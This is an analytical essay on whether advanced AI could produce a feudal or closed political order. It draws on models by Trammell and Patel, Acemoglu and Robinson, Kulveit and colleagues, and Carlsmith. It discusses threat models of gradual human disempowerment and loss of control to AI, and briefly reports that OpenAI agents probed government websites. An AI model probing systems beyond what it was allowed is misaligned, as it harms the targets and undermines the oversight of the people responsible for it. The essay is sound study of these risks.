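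If such machines arrive, what people already own will determine their income. Among American households, the richest 1% hold 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half hold 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others own little besides a house, and Trammell and Patel think houses would gain little value from automation because they aren't used to make chips or robots. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). American income before redistribution has a Gini of 0.42, and they suggest that full automation could push it to something like 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

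Automation would also remove the usual way that outsiders overtake the rich, which is by having better people. At present, money often fails to buy talent, because rich investors have to recognise the right people and persuade them to join, and gifted people often want something other than money. Samuel Langley had a large government grant, but the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, beat him to powered flight in 1903. Newcomers with fewer advantages still sometimes beat large companies by attracting talented people, as OpenAI did for a time against Google. An AI that does research could be copied by anyone who can pay for the computing power, so a bigger budget would reliably buy more research.

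Poor countries would also lose a way to catch up with rich ones. They have tended to grow faster than rich countries over the last 75 years because they could import machines and put underused workers to better use. If labour no longer matters, their incomes relative to rich countries will depend on how much capital they start with. A child's position would depend on how much the parents owned and how much of it they passed on.

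### How far would labour's share fall?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but doubts that it would approach 100%. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) shows that a share near 100% would require one of two extreme conditions: either machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or capital keeps growing faster than labour for ever. The second condition fails if the return on extra machines ever falls below what savers require to keep investing.

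Wear and obsolescence make it more likely that investment eventually stops. Suppose an extra machine always earns at least 25% of its price each year, however many machines exist. If machines lose 10% of their value a year and savers want a 4% return, investment never stops. If machines lose 30% a year, the rate found for AI chips in one study that Trammell and Patel cite, investment eventually stops. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing people, but it also makes existing machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht therefore describes a middle case in which capital's share of income settles between 50% and 70%.

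That would still be a large change. If all capital were as concentrated as American shares are now, an increase in capital's share of national income from 40% to 70% would raise the richest 1%'s income from capital from 22% to 38% of national income. But the people who earn the other 30% by working would have independent means, so society would be unequal without the dependence that makes an order feudal.

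A tiny share for labour doesn't imply poverty either. If the economy grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 3%, total wages would be five times their previous level. Trammell and Patel allow that wages could be very high after full automation. Even if wages vanished, 1% of that economy's output would equal all of today's output. People could live well on gifts of that size, but they would depend on the givers' continued goodwill unless they had a legal right to the money and some means of defending it.

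In *Dos Capital*, a blog post about Trammell and Patel's essay, Zvi complains that people who argue about the economics of AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One such assumption is that humans will continue to own the machines. A reader commenting on the essay argues that AI systems would know far more than human investors about which new kinds of capital were worth having, so the human share of wealth would fall to roughly zero. In that case, today's rich would not become lords. Nearly everyone would depend on machines, which would be closer to losing control to AI than to feudalism.

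### What a simulation adds

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, simulates the change with ten *production functions*, which are formulas that turn labour and capital into output. The paper divides the inputs into human labour, AGI labour, human-owned capital and AGI-owned capital, and tracks what share of income the two AGI inputs receive. In one of the simplest versions, output is

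Q = A × L^α × L_AGI^β × K^γ × K_AGI^δ

where L stands for labour and K for capital, and A sets the overall level of productivity. If each input earns the value of what it adds, the AGI share of income is (β + δ) / (α + β + γ + δ). The simulation holds α at 0.55 and γ at 0.4, and raises β from 0.3 to 0.85 and δ from 0.35 to 0.75. The AGI share therefore rises from 41% to 63%. This is simple arithmetic on numbers that Stiefenhofer chose, and the model gives no reason why they should rise.

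These values also can't all be right, because the four inputs would together earn 1.6 times total output at the start and 2.55 times at the end.

Stiefenhofer reports that the AGI share follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and then a plateau. In the version above, the share depends only on the four exponents, so the shape must come from how the exponents change over time or from how Stiefenhofer rescales the results. Across the ten formulas, AGI displaces people in those that let one input replace another, but not in those that require inputs in fixed proportions. Stiefenhofer also tests a 25% tax on AGI profits, a dividend for everyone and 20% cooperative ownership of AGI capital, and finds that cooperative ownership generally slows the shift most.

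The model does not test whether the result would be feudal. It has no armies and no separate human owners, so its results would be the same whether one person owned all the AGI or eight billion people owned equal shares. The comparison between formulas is the useful part, because it confirms that much depends on how easily machines can replace people.

### How a small lead in returns becomes half of everything

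Take an owner who starts with 1% of all capital and earns and reinvests 10% a year, while everyone else's capital grows at 6%. Each year the ratio of his wealth to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1.10/1.06. It starts at 1 to 99, so he owns half of everything after

ln(99) / ln(1.10/1.06) ≈ 124 years

A yearly levy of about 3.6% on his wealth would stop the rise, because 1.10 × (1 − 0.0364) is 1.06. A 40% tax on his yearly return would have the same effect.

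| Case | Years until half of all capital |
|---|---|
| One owner at 10%, the rest at 6% | 124 |
| One owner at 8%, the rest at 6% | 246 |
| One owner at 7%, the rest at 6% | 489 |
| One owner at 40%, the rest at 30% | 62 |
| Ten owners at 10%, each starting with 1%, the rest at 6% | 59 for the ten together |
| One owner at 10% who pays the levy or spends the equivalent | Never |

The calculation assumes that the owner keeps earning higher returns than others for generations. Trammell and Patel give reasons why this might happen. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, perhaps because they could hire better managers. Small investors also have little access to private firms, and the share of American corporate capital in these firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But AI could give small savers advice as good as any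 endowment's. A very large owner also finds it harder to beat the average, because his own holdings make up so much of that average. The calculation is therefore more believable for an owner's share growing from 1% to 10% than for it growing to half.

Inheritance could produce an aristocracy rather than a single dominant owner. Over a 30-year generation, the owner's wealth grows about threefold relative to everyone else's. If each owner divides their fortune equally among three heirs, each heir will own about 1% of the total, as the founder did, until the family's share becomes large. The family would still own half of everything after 124 years, split among about 81 heirs.

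Trammell and Patel point out that a levy would be easier to justify than income taxes are now, because it would not discourage work. It would still discourage saving, and in an automated economy less saving would mean slower growth. Albrecht adds that while labour still matters, a tax on capital hurts workers, because investors build fewer of the machines that make workers productive. A levy that protects people after full automation could therefore lower their wages beforehand.

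The tax could also be hard to collect. Owners can put new machines in another country, and robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If he reinvests all his returns in the other, he will have twice as much capital there as in the first after about eight years at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate. In 2010 the United States forced Swiss banks to give up their secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. But a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots might be too powerful to threaten.

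### Could several owners stay in balance?

Great wealth depends on somebody protecting it. A share certificate is only a claim that a court will enforce. A state strong enough to guard an owner's factories is usually strong enough to tax them, and if the state is too weak to tax him, he may have to guard them himself. A feudal order therefore requires either a state that has lost control of its richest subjects or owners who have their own forces and no longer need the state. If the owners jointly control a strong state and exempt themselves from tax, they are better described as an oligarchy, which would become authoritarian if one member gained sole control of the state.

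States have subdued armed companies before. The East India Company governed much of India and at one time had an army larger than Britain's. After the rebellion of 1857, the British government took over its territory and army. The company had depended on Parliament for its charter. A future company with robot soldiers and its own chip factories might not depend on a government for anything, but it would have to become that independent before a government noticed and intervened.

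If no state intervened, one owner might absorb the others. The same unequal returns that could lift ten owners above everyone else could also lift one of them above the other nine. Suppose the ten start equal, and one earns 11% a year while the others earn 10%. That owner will have more than the other nine combined after about 243 years. Conquest and mergers could be quicker. Ten powers form 45 pairs, so if each pair has a 0.1% chance per year of merging, by force or agreement, the first absorption comes after about 22 years on average. The process then slows as fewer pairs remain. It takes about 800 years on average to get from ten powers to two, and another 1,000 to get from two to one.

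A balance of power can last if weaker powers unite against the strongest, if defence is much easier than attack, or if new powers keep appearing. Medieval kings created new lords by granting land to their followers. The Holy Roman Empire contained hundreds of small states for centuries, until Napoleon's wars reduced them to a few dozen. In Japan, a civil war that began in 1467 left the lords largely independent, but by the early 1600s a single family had subdued them all. Automation probably makes balance harder to keep, because a lord with robot soldiers doesn't need vassals and has no reason to share his land with them. With machines, a conqueror could also govern conquered land without appointing local rulers who might later break away.

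Feudalism therefore looks more like a transitional state than an end state, since it lasts only while no owner or government can overcome the rest. But it could last for centuries, and its eventual end would make little difference to someone born into dependence. The state that followed would depend on who ended feudalism. An elected government that subdued the owners could restore an open order, while an owner who absorbed his rivals would become a tyrant.

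### The evidence so far

A few companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, pay for much of the world's AI computing power. They are public companies, so pension funds and small investors own part of what they build, but the richest households own most of the shares. Trammell and Patel add that a lot of the wealth from AI arises in private markets, which only large investors can enter.

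Rival models make it harder for any one company to charge whatever it likes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone can download and run, and its results on several reasoning tests were close to those of OpenAI's o1. If free models stay that close to paid ones, customers will have an alternative for many tasks. But running a downloaded model still takes chips and electricity, and sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, have risen sharply since 2022. Free models could therefore shift power from the companies that make models to those that own the hardware.

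The split of income between capital and labour has changed only modestly. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share recently reached 44% in American business outside farming, just above its historical range, while its share across the whole economy is lower and has changed less. AI can't be the main cause of the rise, because labour's share of American income was already falling in the early 2000s. If machines become good substitutes for people, capital's share should rise as companies install more of them. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, so the next few years will be a useful test of whether this is happening.

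Automation may affect young workers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of American 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. Employment of more experienced people in the same jobs was stable or growing. Employers may be using AI for tasks they used to give beginners, while still relying on experienced staff. If so, the effect could spread as AI improves, or it could stop where experience is hard to replace. The employment gap alone doesn't show that AI is the cause, since the exposed industries may have cut hiring for other reasons.

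## What keeps an open society stable, and would advanced AI remove it?

An open society needs a state that can enforce the law and a population that can stop the state from abusing its power. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the economists whose work Garfinkel draws on, plot a country's history as a path on a graph, with the power of society on one axis and the power of the state on the other. They argue that liberty lasts only in a narrow corridor where the two are roughly matched. Outside it, a country has either a despotic state, which dominates its people, or an absent state, which is too weak to govern them. Inside it, the state and society each grow stronger by contending with the other. A government that sets up a police force gives people a reason to organise, and organised people demand services that only a more capable government can provide.

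AI could push a society out of the corridor by making one side much stronger than the other. It could also end the state's need for its people, and that need may be part of why states share power.

### A contest with three outcomes

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn the idea into a formal model. An elite controls the state, which has capacity s, and society has capacity x, both between 0 and 1. State capacity is the ability to tax and to carry out decisions across the country. Society's capacity is the ability to organise and act together. The two sides fight over the country's income, and the elite wins if

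s ≥ x + σ

where σ is luck, which favours neither side on average. When the sides are closely matched, a little more capacity could easily decide the outcome, so both have good reason to invest. When they are far apart, neither does.

Capacity also decays at a rate δ unless somebody maintains it, and building it costs extra below a threshold γ, because the first tax office or trade union is the hardest to set up. If the cost of one more unit of investment starts at c and rises in step with the amount invested, society's capacity changes according to

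dx/dt = max[h(x − s) − max(γ − x, 0) − c, 0] − δ

and the state's follows the same equation with x and s swapped. Here h(x − s) is how much an extra unit of capacity raises a side's chance of winning, and it is largest when x and s are equal.

The model has three stable states. In the inclusive one, the capacities of the state and society both reach 1. In the despotic one, society's capacity is 0 and the state's settles between γ and 1. In the weak one, the state's capacity is 0 and society's settles between γ and 1.

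As a numerical example, let h(x − s) be 1 minus the gap between x and s, and set c = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3. Once x and s are both above 0.3, each grows if the gap is less than 0.6 and shrinks if the gap is larger. The despotic state settles at a capacity of 0.6, compared with 1 for the inclusive state, because a ruler who faces no opposition gains little by building more capacity.

A country's starting balance determines which basin it is in, so the same event can have opposite effects in different countries. Suppose a war forces three countries to each add 0.1 to their state capacity.

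| Society's capacity | State capacity before and after | Long-run outcome without the war | Long-run outcome with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05, then 0.15 | Weak | Weak |
| 0.7 | 0.15, then 0.25 | Weak | Inclusive |
| 0.2 | 0.60, then 0.70 | Inclusive | Despotic |

Acemoglu and Robinson find this pattern in Montenegro, Switzerland and Prussia. Montenegro's clans fought the Ottomans for generations without accepting a central government, and they revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853. The Swiss cantons already had assemblies and a habit of swearing oaths to act together, and the Habsburg threat led them to form a confederation. Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, wanted a better army after the Thirty Years War. In 1653 he persuaded the Estates, the assemblies that had to approve taxes, to grant him money for six years and let him collect it himself.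 Within two years he was taxing without their consent.

The three cases fit the model, but Acemoglu and Robinson chose them knowing how each turned out. Their evidence that inclusive states become stronger than despotic ones is also thin. They estimate that taxes took about 10% of Swiss national income in 1860, against 5% in Prussia. But the Swiss central government collected under 2%, and they found no figures for the cantons, which collected much of the rest. They fill the gap partly with modern data. For example, they note that cantons and towns raised five times as much personal income tax as the federal government in 2018.

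The model gives a more hopeful result when both sides care enough about the distant future. Only the inclusive state is then stable, and every starting point leads there. A weak society would keep building capacity for a contest it might not win for generations. This doesn't show that very long-lived rulers would be less dangerous, because the elite in the model can't stop society from organising, and a patient ruler with good surveillance would certainly try.

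### Had the language models read the book?

Acemoglu and Robinson's book doesn't plot actual countries on its map, because scoring centuries of history takes so much expert judgement. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba do the scoring. For each decade of a country's history, a model listed the main events and trends, then scored the state and society from 0 to 10. It was also given its own scores for earlier decades. The exercise covered twelve countries and cost about $15.

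The models placed most countries where the book does. Britain stays in the corridor throughout, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 end up dominated by the state. Chile leaves the corridor with the 1973 coup and moves back after 1990. The exception is Zambia, which Songhori had classed in advance as a state that exists mainly on paper, but which the models placed inside the corridor by 2020.

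The models almost certainly didn't derive their scores from history alone, which makes the agreement less impressive. The scoring prompt names *The Narrow Corridor*. In the one full exchange that Songhori prints, about Britain from 1829 to 1838, the model's list of events ends with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as an example of a country moving within the corridor. The program then passed that list to the model as the basis for its scores, so the book's answer was at least sometimes in the model's input before it produced a score. The surprising result for Zambia suggests that the models weren't simply reproducing the book, though one surprise among twelve countries is weak evidence.

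Songhori notes that the V-Dem Institute's expert ratings are probably in the models' training data too, so a match with them doesn't prove accuracy. The models' ratings of society's power in China and France were close to V-Dem's in general level, but matched less well on changes from one decade to the next. On changes in the state's power, they hardly matched V-Dem's in most countries. V-Dem's measure of state power was a poor comparison, though, because it covers only control over territory and puts even the Iran of the 1880s near the top.

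A better test would hide the names of the country and the book, or alter the history and see whether the scores change with it. Songhori suggests altered histories as future work. Even accurate scores would be weak evidence that the corridor is an attractor, because only Chile in this set clearly left the corridor and came back.

### The corridor as a limit on disturbance

Salishev (2025), in *The Narrow Corridor of Stable Solutions in an Extended Osipov–Lanchester Model*, starts from equations for two armies that wear each other down, each losing strength in proportion to the size of the other. Let R be the strength of the state and B the strength of society. Salishev's version is

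dR/dt = −βB + μR

dB/dt = −αR + μB

where μ adjusts continuously to keep the total R + B constant. If α and β are positive, the two sides fight until one is gone. Salishev also allows negative values, which mean that each side strengthens the other. Writing α = −a and β = −b, the ratio of state to society, y = R/B, follows

dy/dt = b − ay²

and settles at √(b/a). Salishev calls a the state's "inclusiveness" and b society's "patriotism". If a is zero, the state gives society nothing and society's share shrinks towards nothing, which is autocracy. If b is zero, the state's share shrinks away instead, which is anarchy.

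While a and b are both positive, every starting point leads to the same balance, so the model has nothing narrow about it until a and b start to vary. Salishev lets a vary by up to ā and b by up to b̄, and defines the corridor by the inequality

2√(ab) × m > āM + b̄

where m is the distance from the balance point to the nearer edge of the permitted range of y, and M is the square of the upper edge. "Corridor" here means how much disturbance the balance can survive, and weaker cooperation makes it narrower.

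As stated, though, the inequality doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose a = b = 1, a never changes, b varies by up to 1.5, and neither side's share may fall below 10%. The inequality holds, since 1.78 is more than 1.5. But if b drops to −0.5 because society turns against the state, dy/dt is always negative and the state's share falls to zero. Salishev's proof puts an upper limit on the ratio but no lower limit. In this example the balance is safe if b varies by no more than 0.98.

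The two models predict different ways of losing liberty, and nobody has fitted either to data. In Salishev's model, a state that gradually does less for its people gradually comes to dominate them. Cutting *a* to a quarter of its value doubles the ratio of state to society, and restoring *a* restores the ratio. Acemoglu and Robinson's model has thresholds, like the one-variable model, so the loss can be sudden and hard to reverse.

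### Would AI favour the state or society?

Acemoglu and Robinson don't discuss AI in their paper, but one can add it to the numerical version of their model. Suppose AI gives the elite an advantage k in every contest, so that the elite wins if s + k ≥ x + σ. Take a country where the state and society are both at full capacity.

| The elite's advantage k | Society's chance of winning a contest | Capacity society can lose and still recover |
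|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Up to 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 25% | Up to 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 13% | Up to 0.1 |
| Just above 0.6 | 8% | None, because society gives up |

At an advantage of 0.5, people still organise and sometimes win, so the country might look open to a visitor. Slightly above 0.6, organising is no longer worth the effort, and society's capacity falls to zero without any coup. The elite also lets its own courts and tax offices decay, since its machines win nearly every contest without them. A real ruler might maintain them because they make the country richer, an effect this simple version leaves out.

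AI could also favour society, for example by making it easier to organise or to hide from the police. A large enough advantage for society would make the state wither and push the country out of the other side of the corridor. But in the model, society is a single player. If the groups that gain are companies with their own security forces, most people gain nothing from a weaker state, and the result could be closer to a feudal order than to freedom.

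The best direct evidence so far is Beraja and colleagues' study of Chinese police AI, which suggests that this technology, at least, gives the state an advantage.

### What states have needed people for

The contest models take as given a national income to fight over. People now produce most of that income, which gives them power that doesn't depend on winning fights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could take this power away without a coup or a rebellion by machines.

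Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly give people some of what they want. This is partly because people have explicit control, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. A less visible and perhaps more important reason is that these systems can't run without people. A state needs workers and taxpayers to fund it, soldiers and police to defend it, and officials to carry out its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to educate people and give them political rights. They add that even autocracies had to invest in schools and the rule of law, which helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

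AI would weaken each of these ties. It could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse an order. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, the law could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help. If machines produce most of the income, the state can fund itself by taxing them.

Suppose a country's output is 100, wages are 60 of it, and the state taxes all income at 30%. A general strike stops the machines too, so it threatens the state's whole revenue of 30. After automation, output is 1,000 and wages are 50. Workers pay 15 in tax, nearly as much as the 18 they paid before, but total revenue is now 300. The machines keep running during a strike, so the state loses only 5% of its revenue and can wait for the strikers to give up.

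No politician has to want this. Governments will adopt AI because it is cheaper, because rival states are adopting it, and because AI officials don't build their own power bases. Companies will adopt it for similar reasons and use their profits to lobby against limits. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could keep voting and become richer while losing control over what happens. In the extreme case, people might be unable to afford land and energy that machines can use more profitably. This could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

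A state income for everyone would deal with the poverty but could make the political problem worse, because people would depend on the state for their living when it no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of serving people from the economy to the state, just as the state's reasons for serving them weaken.

Kulveit and colleagues' account relies heavily on the state's need for people, but need alone has often won people very little. For thousands of years rulers depended completely on peasants and gave most of them no say, because scattered villagers could rarely refuse to work all at once. People have leverage when the state needs something from them and they can withhold it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model covers the ability to organise, and AI threatens both that ability and the state's need for people.

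People can also have influence without being needed. Retired people do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, but democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. Political rights can therefore protect people who have no economic leverage. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, so their example doesn't show that these rights would survive if nobody had economic leverage.

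### The lesson of oil states

Some states already live on income that their citizens don't produce, usually from oil in the standard examples. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate what an AI-funded state might be like. Citizens who pay no tax participate less in politics, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the army and leading families. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a similar argument about parts of Africa, that states which don't raise taxes are never forced to negotiate with their citizens. Prussia's ruler stopped negotiating once he could collect money himself.

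Salishev's model has no income from outside society, but it is easy to add. If the state's own assets make it grow at a rate g, the ratio of state to society follows

dy/dt = b + gy − ay²

With a = b = 1, society has half of the total strength when g is 0, 29% when g is 2 and 9% when g is 10. Society's share falls even though the state still gives it as much per unit of state strength as before, so the state doesn't have to become hostile.

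Most oil states are autocracies, as Garfinkel's account of democracy would predict, but it is hard to tell whether oil made them so. The Gulf monarchies were monarchies before they sold any oil. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the late 1960s, and it still is one. Oil money may strengthen whatever regime is already there, which would explain both cases. If income from AI works the same way, the institutions a country has when automation arrives will matter a great deal.

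Norway is only partly reassuring, because it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work. The Gulf states need workers too, but many of them are foreigners whom the government can send home. No oil state has ever been able to do entirely without human workers or soldiers, so a comparison with them probably understates how much leverage people would lose under full automation.

### Would people let it happen?

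Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one treat people as onlookers. He finds that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh only make things worse. In real societies, people notice what a technology is doing to them, argue about it and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt training data. Jedlička expects more of it, partly because many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. He imagines a bloc of people who live off the AI industry facing a bloc of people it has displaced.

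Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is global and permanent. The European Union, for example, has stronger worker protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, while China's Communist Party can control both the technology and public debate about it.

His main proposal is to separate two events that writers usually treat as one. The *technological singularity* is the arrival of AI that transforms the world. The *social singularity* is the point at which people respond to the prospect of such AI strongly enough to change how it develops. The social singularity could come first, and a widespread belief that people will be disempowered could then lead them to prevent it.

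The criticism about feedback is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but their answer is mainly a list of pressures against it. They say little about strikes, parties or revolts, or how strong a movement would need to be to succeed. If even a few large countries held back for a generation, Kulveit and colleagues would need to give much more support for the words "global" and "permanent".

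But Jedlička shows only that the path would be rough, not that it would lead somewhere else. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events could largely follow the gradual accounts for a long time before any revolt. He also mentions the claim that AI policing would prevent a revolution, but gives no reason to think it wrong. His historical examples can't settle this, because those rebels faced human soldiers.

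Whether countries can stay different depends on how much growth they lose by keeping people in charge. If one country grows at 3% a year because it insists on human workers and officials, and another automates and grows at 5%, the second will pull ahead by a factor of 2.6 in 50 years. The first could probably stay independent. If automation allows growth of 30% a year, the factor is over 100,000, and the slower country keeps its way of life only if the faster one lets it. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect countries to start out on different paths, but he doesn't estimate how much growth they would lose, so it is unclear how long they could stay on them.

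Timing matters too, because the people with the strongest reason to resist may have the least power to do so. If beginners are the first to lose work, as data on young workers suggest they may be, they will have no labour to withhold. The Writers Guild of America, by contrast, could bargain over AI in 2023 because the studios still needed its members to write scripts.

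## What would make an open, participatory order stable?

An open order can last because it rarely breaks down, or because people soon restore it when it does. Suppose again that an open society has a 1% chance of closing each year and a closed one has a 0.05% chance of opening, which leaves society open about 5% of the time in the long run. Either halving the chance of closing or doubling the chance of opening would raise that share to about 9%. Halving the chance of closing lengthens the average open period from 100 years to 200, while doubling the chance of opening shortens the average closed period from 2,000 years to 1,000. Only the shorter closed periods help people who already live under a tyranny.

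The ways in which openness could end suggest five conditions for keeping it.

| Condition | What happens without it | Does it make openness harder to leave? | Does it make return easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society can defend itself without one unaccountable centre | Frightened people accept a protector they can't remove | Yes | Partly, because a usurper inherits less machinery |
| Ordinary people keep real bargaining power | Rulers can ignore them | Yes | Yes |
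| Open societies keep pace with less scrupulous rivals | Rivals conquer them, buy them or write the rules | Yes | Yes, because people in closed countries can see an alternative |
| Society detects and corrects its errors | Small failures build up into a crisis | Somewhat | Yes |
| Institutions resist capture from within | Officials use lawful powers to stay in office | Yes | Little |

The conditions for a stable open order can conflict. If a country puts all its AI research under one office to keep pace with a rival, it gives anyone seeking power a reason to capture that office. Keeping pace takes priority here, because a rival that gets far enough ahead can undo all the other conditions.

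### Races that nobody wants

Two competitors are enough to create a multipolar trap. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to test a new system carefully or rush it out. The table gives A's score first and B's second.

| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests carefully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each.

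In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But companies don't always behave like the players in the table. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press. If an accident would do more harm to the company that rushes than to its rivals, a company is better off being cautious even when no other company is.

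Repetition can also end the trap, because each company can punish the other by rushing from then on. Let d be the chance, after each round, that there will be another, and let n be the number of rounds before anyone discovers a cheat. Careful testing is then the better choice if

dⁿ ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

d has to be at least 33% if the others detect cheating after one round, and at least 76% if detection takes four. If a successful cheat scores 20 instead of 4, because winning the race is worth so much, these thresholds rise to 89% and 97%. Agreements to slow down AI therefore depend on quick detection and on nobody being able to win outright before the others react.

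In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that a country expecting very fast progress has a strong incentive to break its promise and leap ahead before its competitor finds out. But spying would make it hard to race in secret, and leaders who are already on top have little wish to gamble on a new world order. He adds that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. This is true for anyone who gains less from each extra slice, as most people do, but not for a leader who cares mainly about being ahead.

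Agreement is harder with more parties. If each party has a 95% chance of keeping its word, two parties will both keep it 90% of the time, but 20 parties will all keep it only 36% of the time.

### Rivals that enjoy the race

Coordination can end a race that every party dislikes, but according to Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the harder case is a rival that does not want to stop.

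Carlsmith starts from the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever their ruthless competitors do to gain resources, and differ only in how they use the resources afterwards. Someone who wants to make people happy and an AI system that only wants to make paperclips would then compete on equal terms. His main counterexample is a "locust", which values growth and consumption for their own sake. Suppose that burning up a galaxy gets a coloniser to the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maker would agree to a slower race because it would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips. The locust would not agree, because nobody can offer it anything it values more than the speed.

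This differs from the worry that people will lose their jobs. Carlsmith thinks that human labour will be wildly uncompetitive after AGI, but AI systems could still compete on behalf of human values, much as a hired guard protects somebody else's children. It also differs from the technical problem of making AI pursue the goals we give it. Even if engineers solved it, some goals might take more resources to pursue than others.

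He lists several such costs. The table applies them to open societies and adds a possible reply to each.

| Kind of cost | How it could hurt an open society | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | Its people want to enjoy some of what they produce, while a rival reinvests everything | A smaller society can survive if defence is easy |
| Moral limits | It won't lie, steal or strike first | A state that keeps its word finds allies more easily |
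| Harmful methods | Exploitation or tyranny may turn out to be more efficient | Frightened officials hide bad news from tyrants |
| Vulnerable people | It has to reserve land, food and clean air for humans | These may cost little in a very rich economy |
| Keeping its values | It spends effort on checking that its AI systems and institutions haven't drifted | A rival that skips this may lose sight of its own aims |
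| Persuasion | A rival's ideas may be easier to spread than its own | People may also want to move to the freer country |
| Caution | It stops to think and test | A reckless rival has more accidents |

Supporters of liberal democracy often point out that free countries have won most of the big contests so far. Carlsmith rightly responds that a hundred years of data is "a little underpowered" as a study of all possible political strategies. Those contests also took place while every army and factory needed people.

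He concedes that he chose the rival himself. One can imagine a competitor with an advantage over almost any set of values, but that competitor still has to come into existence and grow. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. He also thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and so might be conscious. Still, he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it.

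The usual remedy is to stop such competitors from arising or growing too strong. That takes a great deal of control from above, which could itself become a tyranny or halt all change. Preventing catastrophe poses the same dilemma, except that the threat there is dangerous weapons rather than ruthless values. One commenter on the talk thinks the remedy is often unnecessary. He thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, so he estimates that ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value.

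How long an open society can survive its costs depends on whether they reduce its size once or slow its growth every year. Suppose that an attacker must be D times as large as the defender to win. If openness costs a fifth of output once and for all, a rival that is otherwise equal will be 1.25 times as large, and any D above 1.25 keeps the open society safe. If openness instead slows growth by g a year, two societies that start equal reach the dangerous ratio after

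ln(D) / g years

With D = 3, a growth gap of one percentage point gives 110 years and a gap of ten points gives 11. Raising D to 10 roughly doubles both times. Making defence easier therefore gives lasting protection against a one-off cost, but only delays the effects of slower growth.

### Could the cooperators get there first?

Rutt and Schmachtenberger describe Game B and the "third attractor" as orders that would end rivalry rather than win it. They say more about what the new order must achieve than about who would hold power in it, so one can test only the underlying idea that people can build a cooperative society inside a competitive one.

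The scores from the trap give some support to this. Let r be the share of a cooperator's dealings that are with other cooperators. The cooperator averages 3r, while someone who cheats in a population of mostly cheats averages about 1. So cooperators do better if more than a third of their dealings are with each other, and a community that chooses its members carefully could prosper and grow. But it can't choose who attacks it. Game B needs some means of defence until nearly everybody has joined, and a group that acquires one has begun to take part in the rivalry that Game B is meant to replace.

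Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, claims that intelligence will settle into hierarchy and competition if AGI is invented before decentralised collective intelligence, and into cooperation if the order is reversed. Decentralised collective intelligence means networks that solve problems together without a central controller. According to Williams, a later change from one outcome to the other is "structurally infeasible".

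Williams largely assumes that an open order would be stable, describing a decentralised order as one that optimises for the fitness of the whole group, which already implies cooperation. Williams supports the claim that the change can't be undone with analogies, for example to technologies that became standard because they were early and to the way wealth accumulates. Williams also illustrates the claim with mathematical models and proposes testing it with simulations and historical case studies.

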